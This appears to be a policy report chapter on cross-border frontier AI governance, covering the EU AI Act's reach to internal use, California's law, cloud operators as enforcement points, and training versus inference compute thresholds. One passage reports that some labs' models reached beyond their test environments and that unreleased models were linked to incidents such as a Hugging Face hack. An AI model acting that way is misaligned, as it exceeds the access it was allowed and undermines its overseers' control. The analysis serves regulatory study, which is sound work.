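A developer that excluded the EU from the beginning would have very few obligations under the Act. It would avoid them by giving up European customers, and training in Abu Dhabi would make no difference.

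Lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies to the last stage at all. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question and sets out arguments on both sides.

The argument that the AI Act covers internal use starts with its rules on AI systems. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", which seems to include engineers in Dublin using the model through an in-house coding tool. If the engineers are in California but their code runs in a French hospital, the provision on output used in the Union might apply instead.

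Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise gives such models no exemption for internal use.

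The opposing case relies on the wording of Article 2, which covers models only when they are placed on the market. Putting into service applies only to systems, so an in-house tool in Dublin may trigger the rules for systems but not the duties tied to the 10^25 threshold for models. A developer that gives nobody else access hasn't obviously made its model available on any market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models developed and used only for scientific research. Recital 97 is no more binding than recital 106, and it has its own exception for research and prototyping.

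The outcome could depend on whether the developer has already sold the model. The developer in the example has sold its model in the EU, so it can't claim that the model is still in development before release. If it trained a successor and never sold it, it could claim for years that the successor was still in development.

Pistillo proposes to reconcile these provisions according to how the company uses the model. Research and testing before staff start using the model would stay outside the Act. After that, the Act would apply unless they use the model only for scientific research. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would fall under the Act. It is harder to say whether building the next commercial model counts as scientific research.

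This would be a sensible rule, but it requires a broad reading of "placing on the market". That reading is most convincing when staff in the EU use the model or a product sold in the EU depends on it. If the model runs in Abu Dhabi for engineers in California and affects nothing in Europe, the Act probably doesn't apply.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Companies have temporarily kept models to themselves before. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. By late 2026, some employees wanted to keep models internal permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes debates at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones,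 and many employees doubt that these models can be released safely.

The employees' motive is safety, and nothing in the report suggests that anybody wants to avoid the AI Act. But the developer could still avoid most of the Act's duties, because these begin when a model reaches the market, and the models that most need outside checks would never get there.

A model can do harm without being on sale. Mills blames unreleased models for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts during training. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

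Some people in this debate favor letting companies keep a model private but sell products for science, mathematics or business that give outsiders some access to its abilities. In the EU, this would probably bring the model back under the Act. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product sold there, or uses it in an internal process that is essential to a service for others. A private model would therefore count if a drug-discovery service passed each European customer's question to it. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model that had only helped engineers write the service's software.

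Regulators might also learn about hidden models from the paperwork for public ones. As Pistillo notes, developers that sign the Code of Practice have to describe how they plan to improve a model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### California's law and the White House Accord

A passage that Pistillo quotes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires "large frontier developers" to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. A developer therefore can't avoid this duty by cancelling a release.

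The quoted text places the duty on the developer and doesn't mention where the training takes place or where the chips are. Under this wording, a company whose engineers in San Francisco use a model running in Abu Dhabi has to manage the risk just as it would if the model ran in Oregon. California has practical leverage over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta because all four have their headquarters in the state. It would have much less leverage over a developer with no staff, property or customers there, and such a developer could also dispute California's right to regulate what it does in another country.

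The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also starts before release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during both training and deployment
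- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board that receives all their reports

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments, so the promise would make little sense if it covered only models already on sale.

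Mascellino reports no exception for data centers abroad. The commitments concern companies that train frontier models, so OpenAI's promise would presumably also apply to a model it trained in Abu Dhabi. A signatory that claimed otherwise would have to explain why a model trained in the Gulf needed less monitoring than one trained in Texas.

But the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike the EU's Act, the Accord has no fines for companies that break their promises, and no Chinese developer signed it.

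### Developers that don't need the market

Even if a rule applies wherever a model was trained, regulators need a way to make the developer comply. The Commission can threaten a company with the loss of its European sales, and it can collect a fine more easily if the company has offices or bank accounts in Europe. Both penalties would probably work on ByteDance wherever it trains its models, because it has a large European business through TikTok.

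The EU's enforcement powers would work badly against a small developer with no European revenue that publishes its model as a free download. If the developer ignored the duty to appoint a representative, the Commission could impose a fine but might have nothing to seize, and it would need another government's help to collect it. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't delete copies already downloaded. The EU could put pressure on European companies that host the model or build products on it, but private users would be harder to stop.

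Even when a developer cooperates, most of the evidence about it comes from the developer itself. The Commission can ask how much compute a training run in Abu Dhabi used, but it can't send inspectors there without the UAE's consent. Satellite images might expose a developer that reported a hundredth of the true figure, though they couldn't show whether a model had used slightly more or less than 10^25 FLOP.

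The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer working solely for a defence ministry could fall outside it even if the ministry were in the EU.

Most frontier developers would lose a lot of money by staying out of Europe to avoid safety tests, because they spend billions on training and need large markets to earn that money back. That could change if a company's best model became more valuable for doing research in-house than as a product. The company could then keep the model out of Europe without losing any planned sales.

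## Cloud operators as a way for governments to reach data centers abroad

The European Commission would depend on the developer for most of its evidence about a training run in Abu Dhabi. But the company that runs the data center also has records of the run, and its headquarters may be in a country that wants to regulate AI. Some researchers therefore want governments to oversee AI developers through data center operators, including at the operators' sites abroad.

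### Four jobs for an operator

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud operators secure AI systems against theft, keep records of their customers, verify what those customers are doing, and help enforce the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering by checking identities, keeping records, and refusing suspicious payments.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer asks to rent 50,000 H100 chips for three months, which is enough to pass the threshold. The operator checks who owns the developer, asks what it plans to train, and requests proof that it has notified the regulator. If the developer says it will train several small models, the operator can check whether the chips' activity fits that description. If the activity looks more like one large run, the operator can ask for an explanation,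 report the developer or cut off its access.

The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models, but it didn't require them to stop a dangerous run. The November 2026 export rule now requires operators, in practice, to check for Chinese customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's advice to its clients.

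### What an operator can see

Operators already collect much of the necessary data so that they can bill customers and keep the machines running. The table is based on an overview by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial operators.

| Data | Do operators have it? | What it can reveal | Can a customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Often |
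| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Almost never |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the chips are working on one job | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Activity of the chips inside each server | Some do | The type and amount of computing | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Code and training data | No | What the model is learning | Not applicable |

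A cloud operator can rule out most customers from its billing records alone. Ten thousand H100s running at top speed for 90 days would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations, so a customer who rents that many can't reach 10^26 in that time. A customer with 20,000 could reach 1.5 × 10^26 at top speed, but only 6 × 10^25 at a more typical 40% of that speed. To tell whether that customer had passed 10^26, the operator would need to know how hard the chips had worked, which it can estimate from their power use or built-in counters.

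Training also looks different from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. An inference service receives requests and sends answers all day. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software used technical data from an MIT computing cluster to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake leads an operator to report an innocent company. The patterns also change as training methods do. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates a huge number of attempts at tasks, which may look a lot like inference.

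An operator can't tell whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities, because that would require access to the developer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually help. With this technique, the chip keeps the customer's work in a sealed area and certifies selected facts about it, such as the result of a particular test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had not yet been fully proven in commercial use. For now, operators can help enforce a rule about the size of a training run much better than a rule about safety tests.

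A developer could also hide the size of a run by using several operators one after another. It could train for a month with the first, then copy the unfinished model to the second and continue there. This avoids the communication problems of training at several sites at once. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a threshold slightly above today's models would force the developer to find more than ten large operators. Their argument holds only if governments raise the threshold as models grow. A developer could already divide a run the size of Grok 4's among six operators and stay below 10^26 operations with each.

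Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation used. A company that uses 50,000 H100s for only a month would stay below the threshold, but the regulator would have good reason to ask where it went next.

### Customers who leave

Heim and colleagues warn that if only one country imposes these duties, customers and operators may move to countries with weaker rules. Malicious customers and those running high-risk projects would gain the most from moving. Heim and colleagues don't estimate how many would move, and call for research on how easily the market could shift.

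A rule that also covers operators' data centers abroad is harder to escape than one that covers only data centers at home. A developer that moved from Amazon's data centers in Virginia to Amazon's data centers in Singapore would still be dealing with an American company. To escape the rule, it would have to find an operator based outside the United States with enough spare chips.

Heim and colleagues' answer is for countries to adopt similar duties for their operators. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. But most governments want to stop organized crime, while some might welcome AI companies fleeing regulation. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

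The United States and its allies could make chip sales conditional on joining the scheme, which would give reluctant governments a reason to take part. This could hurt American chipmakers, and it would work only while the countries in the scheme control the best chips. Complaints about the AI Diffusion Rule also suggest that allies would resent a scheme that the United States designed alone.

Harmonization could work without every government if it included the home countries of the cloud operators that can support a frontier training run. There may be few of these countries.

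### The review of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues studied who operates data centers outside the United States. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, using a standard question in Perplexity, an AI search tool, and following up with ordinary searches where the answer was unclear. They checked each entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

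Few projects published their chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough proxy for computing power. This means a $10 billion project counts a hundred times as much as a $100 million one.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
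| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but these accounted for almost half of the money. If investment is a fair guide to computing power, the United States could reach about half of the world's foreign computing capacity through its own companies. Richardson and colleagues add this to an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. The remaining 46% is abroad, and American companies operate 48% of that, so the total is

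0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

With the figure for AI projects, it rises to 80%. Richardson and colleagues call the 76% a rough approximation. It would reach 93% if American companies ran every project without a known operator, but it could also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centers and American companies are less likely to operate there. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the biggest cloud companies use, and the share may differ for smaller ones.

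Investment is an imperfect proxy too. Construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts on chips, and many projects didn't disclose their cost. The search question was about "sovereign" computing projects, so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centers. Richardson and colleagues also counted a company as an operator if it ran the building or provided the cloud service. A company that only runs the building, while its customers install their own servers, sees much less of what the chips are doing than a cloud provider does.

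Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the deals that now matter for training abroad. Stargate UAE, at about $30 billion, equals a twelfth of the dataset's total value, and its American operators would raise the American share. The boom in Malaysia may have lowered that share, because several of the biggest operators there aren't American.

### Oxford's map of cloud chips

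Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at Oxford and the Australian National University, studied the question by data center location rather than by operator. *Compute North vs. Compute South* maps where customers could rent Nvidia chips from six big American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. The companies had 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centers near a city), and 101 of those regions offered the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22.

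The study used the age of the chips to separate places suited to training from places suited to inference. Seventeen countries and territories, the "Compute North", had A100 or H100 chips, which developers were using at the time to train large models. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which was slow for training but still adequate for many inference tasks. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had none of these chips for rent. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

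According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, governments in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit before training begins, while those in the Compute South would mostly be limited to deciding which finished models may run on local chips.

The map shows where chips were available but not how many, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. It also goes out of date quickly. In 2023, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were in the Compute South, while Norway and the UAE were in the Compute Desert. Chinese developers have since rented powerful chips in Southeast Asia and Norway, and the UAE is building one of the world's largest AI sites. A country can evidently go from having no AI chips for rent to hosting large training runs within a few years.

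A later Oxford census added three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware suited to training and nine had only hardware for inference.

### Two counts, two answers

A government's view of its own power may differ greatly depending on whether it counts the data centers on its soil or those its companies run. The table shows the host country and the operator's home country for four sites discussed earlier.

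| Data center | State with authority over the territory | Home state of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | United States |
| Google's project in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States |
| Nscale's site in Norway, where ByteDance rents chips | Norway | United Kingdom |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | China | China |

The United States has authority over two of these sites through their operators, although none is on its territory. Britain also has authority, through the operator, over a site in Norway that a Chinese company depends on, while Malaysia has to share its authority over Google's project with the United States.

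The Oxford researchers found a similar gap. ITPro reports that 33 countries host AI chips, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have domestic companies operating them. This result is partly due to the researchers' census, which covered only American, Chinese and European cloud companies and so would have missed a Brazilian or Indian operator.

American chips are even more widespread than American operators. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. But export controls work best before chips are delivered, while an operator can cut off a customer's access to chips that arrived years ago. Operators are therefore a useful addition to chip controls, especially if other countries eventually learn to make competitive chips.

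### When home and host disagree

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Germany, where a German developer is training a model. Two hypothetical laws apply to the company. The American one requires it to report every training run above 10^26 operations, and to stop the run if the developer hasn't passed a safety review. The German one forbids it to give a customer's records to a foreign government. A German court has ordered the company to honor its contract and let the run continue.

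A cloud company based in Seattle can probably retrieve records from its data center in Germany without leaving its headquarters, so it can obey a US government order without anyone entering the German building. The United States already claims a similar power under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Germany could fine the company for handing over the records, but it couldn't undo the disclosure.

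The order to stop the run is a bigger problem for Germany. Engineers in Seattle can close the developer's account within minutes. The German court could impose daily fines or seize the building. But seizing it would give the court the chips without the company's software, passwords or engineers, so the training might stay interrupted for weeks.

If Germany instead ordered the run to stop and the United States ordered it to continue, Germany would have the advantage. It could cut the power, and an American order wouldn't turn it back on. Either government can therefore stop the run fairly easily, which helps a regulator that wants to halt a dangerous one. But a developer using a foreign operator needs the cooperation of both governments to keep training.

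The company would compare the penalties. Its executives and most of its property are in the United States, so it would probably obey Washington if it had to choose, unless its European business was so large that doing so would ruin the company. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts through diplomacy, as they did when the CLOUD Act created overlapping claims.

Heim and colleagues suggest a compromise for close allies. The American company would report the run to Germany, because the customer is German, and Germany would share some of the information with the United States. This would remove the conflict over records. The two governments would still have to agree on who could order a halt, and the arrangement requires more trust than the United States has with China.

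### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers may not want the company that stores their data to report on them. The American government's 2024 proposal for identity checks gave them some reason to worry, because it covered every foreign customer of American cloud services, however small. A government advisory committee said such broad checks would threaten privacy and make American companies less competitive, and it doubted that the checks would stop cyberattacks.

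Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to customers with enough chips to train or run frontier models. These are mostly large companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people more than companies. Operators could also keep most records to themselves and contact the government only if they suspected a violation.

This answers the objection for ordinary users but not for AI developers, whose chip use could reveal when their next model will be ready and how large it is. A foreign government would find that valuable. European courts have also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements did too little to protect Europeans' privacy. An agreement to share AI developers' records could face a similar challenge if the records identify individual employees.

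### Host countries that want their own operators

Many governments support local data centers because they want to depend less on foreign powers, so they are unlikely to welcome a plan in which the operator takes orders from its home state. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as operational control, which includes being able to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A host country doesn't have full operational control if a company in Seattle can switch off its data centers.

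The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is one response. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes its four tiers of European ownership and location requirements, which are meant to keep foreign companies from operating cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. American companies have responded to such concerns by selling "sovereign" services. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services give customers more domestic control but often change the form of their dependence on foreign suppliers.

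If a sovereign service really prevents the operator from seeing or stopping a customer's work, the operator can't see or stop it for a safety regulator either. The same is true of confidential computing, which Heim and colleagues recommend partly because it could stop governments from forcing operators to hand over sensitive data. To allow oversight, designers would have to let the operator confirm a few agreed facts, such as the amount of computation, while keeping everything else hidden.

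Some host countries will accept foreign operators anyway. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the technological frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about sovereignty. But if the US government often used American operators to overrule host governments, those governments would have a stronger reason to build up local competitors, and the American share of foreign data centers would shrink.

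A host government can also collect its own information. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data center operators of any nationality to register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

### Developers that own their data centers

An operator is most useful to a regulator when it's independent of the developer, because an operator that profits from a model's success has little reason to report a problem with its training. For frontier models, the operator often isn't independent. SpaceX and Meta own two of the world's five largest AI data centers and develop models themselves. Other developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies, as Anthropic has to Amazon.

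Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. Since such a company might report falsely, they also suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protection and rules like those for corporations that run their own banks. Governments could make a company's operating licence or its access to new chips depend on compliance.

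If Meta trained a model in its own data center in Norway, the United States would still have authority over the company, but the US regulator would have no cloud company's records to check Meta's account against. The regulator might get some evidence from chip suppliers, the local power company or Norway's register, but none of these would have as much information about the training run as an independent cloud company.

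## Whether compute rules should target training or inference

A cloud operator can estimate how many operations a customer performs, but lawmakers have to decide which operations count. So far they have mostly chosen training. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the revoked American one of 10^26 both apply to the computation used to train a model. According to *Beyond Training*, neither imposes any duty based on the computation used to run it. Some researchers want rules on inference as well. A government could also regulate the developer as a company, regardless of whether it is using its chips for training or inference.

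### The case for training

Training creates most of the abilities that worry regulators, so a rule on training can take effect before anyone can use, steal or copy the model. If a government learns during a training run that the developer has poor security, it can stop the run, whereas after a leak it would have to look for copies.

Large training runs are few and expensive, which made them a convenient target for regulation, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. They need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find the companies responsible by tracking those resources. Researchers can also roughly predict a model's performance from the amount of compute and data, which gives governments time to prepare. The burden falls on large companies that can afford it, not on ordinary users.

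Ansari (2026) cautions in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

Better algorithms also make fixed thresholds less useful. *Beyond Training*, which Ansari also wrote, estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. If an ability takes just over 10^26 FLOP this year, a developer could reach it next year with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below a 10^26 threshold.

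### How visible a training site is

AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. The equipment that expels this heat has to be outdoors, and Epoch AI uses satellite images of it to identify large sites. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centers by their heat.

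This works much better for some training runs than for others. The table shows what a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days with H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. It assumes 1.45 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the power used by other computing equipment.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 5 MW |
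| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 47 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 163,000 | 240 MW |

A 240-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 5-megawatt cluster could fit in one corner of an ordinary data center. So satellites won't help the European Commission find a developer that has only just passed 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips make such runs even harder to spot, because Nvidia's GB200 does the same work with a little over half the power.

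Even a very large site may not be training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's total. Power readings don't prove that a site is training a frontier model either, since climate simulations and financial models also run on large computers for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often a detector based on power use would raise a false alarm.

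### When inference overtakes training

To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also has to work backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about 4 FLOP more, for a total of 6. With N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimates are

training ≈ 6ND FLOP

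inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token.

Inference therefore overtakes training after 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (N = 2 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (D = 4 × 10^13) takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the EU threshold. Each token of inference takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so total inference compute equals training compute after 120 trillion tokens.

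If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the service processes a trillion tokens a day, and inference will have used as much compute as training after 120 days. With a million such users, that would take almost 33 years. A rule that covers only training therefore soon misses most of the computation for a popular model, but covers nearly all of it for a model with few users.

### What the formula leaves out

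The formula omits the extra computation needed to relate each token to everything before it in a long conversation. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the parameters used.

It also counts operations rather than hours of chip time, and chips usually run further below their top speed in inference than in training. If inference were a third as efficient as training, the two would have used equal chip time after 40 trillion tokens, or 40 days in the example with 100 million users.

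Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further because part of the training is itself inference. Generating the model's attempts at each task takes 2N FLOP per token, and learning from them takes about 6N. If the model learns from every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the training computation. If the developer discards three out of four attempts, the model generates four tokens for each one it learns from. Generation then takes 8N FLOP for every 6N spent on learning, which raises inference's share to 57%.

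Developers also spend a lot on work before the final training run, such as testing ideas on small models, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public.

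If the final run in the example were 10% of all the computation behind the model, the total would be 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and inference would need 1,200 days to catch up instead of 120. The real total is probably lower, because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers rarely disclose how they use their chips, so most figures come from press reports and estimates. The table gives approximate shares of compute for two companies. The OpenAI figure for 2024 and the Anthropic figure are shares of spending.

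| Developer and year | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |

The 2024 figures depend on how research spending is counted. According to the reports Epoch AI used, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, which would make inference 31% of the total. But the $1 billion reflects research costs spread over several years. The table instead uses Denain and Wu's estimate of about $5 billion for all of that year's research and training compute.

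Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the even split for OpenAI in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used projections reported near the end of the year, which implied $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. These shares may already be out of date. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), more than four-fifths of its total for 2025.

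Part of the difference between the two companies comes from accounting. Customers can use both companies' models through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and counts it as its own, but OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. That compute may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own total. Adding that much would raise the inference share for OpenAI's models in 2025 from about 50% to 60%.

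Estimates for the whole industry also conflict. The International Energy Agency thinks the shift to inference has already happened, but according to Brookings, the consulting firm McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference wouldn't overtake training until 2027. These estimates measure energy, while the company figures mostly measure money, and the industry includes many firms that never train a frontier model.

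A law that treated training and inference differently would have to define the difference between them. For example, a developer that runs a finished model to write training data for the next one could plausibly call that work either training or inference.

### The case for inference

A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to tools or asking it the same question many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard programming problem on each independent attempt, and an automatic test recognizes a correct solution. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with no additional training compute.

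*Beyond Training* gives an example in which an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24, because the developer uses far more compute on each answer. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a training threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of existing models or expand a model it already has.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that such methods were undermining rules based on training, because leading companies were reportedly getting disappointing results from ever larger training runs on internet text. Even if those runs still work, a training threshold becomes less reliable as soon as developers have another good way to improve their models.

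Harm usually happens when somebody uses a model. The same model can help one person repair a security flaw and another exploit it, and its training compute is identical in both cases. A company that runs the model can see requests, refuse some and close accounts. Governments without large training clusters also have more influence over inference than over training.

But a compute threshold is poorly suited to this. If each of the 50 attempts uses 10,000 tokens, the example model performs 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which takes a single H100 about eight minutes at 40% of top speed. A limit low enough to cover this would also cover much harmless work. Rules on inference therefore have to be based on who is using a model and what they ask it to do. That raises privacy problems that training rules avoid, and *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications.

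Supporters of inference rules also point out that anyone can run a published model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Regulating training can't undo a release, so any later rule has to regulate use. But most inference rules don't reach people who run a model on their own machines either, because no provider monitors their requests.

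### Twenty ways to govern inference

*Beyond Training* is the most detailed attempt to work out which inference rules are practical. Ansari collected 20 measures from research papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Some monitor what a model is doing, some verify that records are accurate, and the rest restrict what users or models can do. Ansari rated each by whether the technology for it already exists.

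| Rating | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying account holders, filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests, restricting inference to a region, suspending a customer |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran; logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
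| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

A measure counts as deployable if at least one major provider already sells or uses the technology behind it, often for billing or preventing abuse. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A deployable measure may still fail if someone tries to defeat it.

Ansari assessed 20 measures against opponents with low, medium or high resources. These opponents could be developers, companies that run models, users, or people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Thirteen of the measures were adequate against users with few resources, but only three were adequate against users with the resources of a state.

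The results for companies that run models matter most for relocation. Only two measures, proof from secure hardware and signed records of the tools a model calls, were adequate against such a company with medium resources. None was adequate against a state running a model itself. Nearly all the measures need the provider to cooperate, so a company that runs its own servers in a lenient country could leave them out.

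These ratings are largely one person's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20 measures and agreed exactly on five, rating the other two one step further from deployment. Ansari confirmed the providers' features by searching their documents for keywords instead of reading them in full; Amazon's alone ran to about 4,800 pages. All four providers are American, and the ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

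Some of the evidence will also soon be out of date. One deployable measure is reporting the results of tests of a model's abilities, and Ansari's evidence for it includes an OpenAI testing service that the company had already planned to close on November 30, 2026.

The 15 deployable measures show that a government could demand a lot from cooperative providers fairly soon, but they are much weaker evidence that it could control a provider that wanted to avoid the rules.

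### Telling training from inference

If the law treats training and inference differently, someone has to tell them apart. An operator can look at patterns of chip activity and network traffic, and can check whether copies of the model are being saved regularly. Developers save these copies during training in case a chip fails, but they don't need to when running a finished model.

Ansari's hardware paper rates this kind of classification as ready for use with cooperative customers. It cites the experiment on MIT's computing cluster as evidence that software can identify AI training, but that experiment distinguished between types of AI model, not between training and inference.

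The paper also mentions a signal based on the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add numbers. This can help distinguish AI from other computing, but it is probably less useful for telling training from inference, since both consist mostly of such operations. Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer divides a run among several operators.

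*Beyond Training* includes a measure also called "workload classification", but it sorts requests to a finished model into types such as coding or recalling facts, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training for an operator to distinguish from inference, because the chips that generate the model's attempts do the same work as chips used to serve customers. One clue is that a reinforcement learning run has to send these chips new parameters every few steps, while a company serving customers may keep the same parameters for weeks.

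A developer could hide this clue by renting the writing chips from one operator and the learning chips from another. The first operator would see a model that seemed to be answering questions, except that it was updated frequently. The second would see a training run much smaller than the real one.

Sometimes the same computation serves both training and inference. If a coding assistant writes a program for a customer and the developer later trains the model on whether the customer kept it, generating that program both served the customer and formed part of the training process.

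An operator could avoid the problem by reporting all of a customer's computation, but a threshold designed for training would then catch ordinary services. Serving the example model to 100 million users takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, which would reach 10^25 FLOP every 25 days without any training.

### The case for regulating companies

A rule for the whole company would make much of this sorting unnecessary. A developer's duties to assess its most capable models, protect them and report serious incidents would apply whether a model is in training, in testing or in use by staff. They would also cover experiments and unreleased models, which a rule about the final training run could miss. California's frontier AI law already works partly this way, since its duties extend to internal use.

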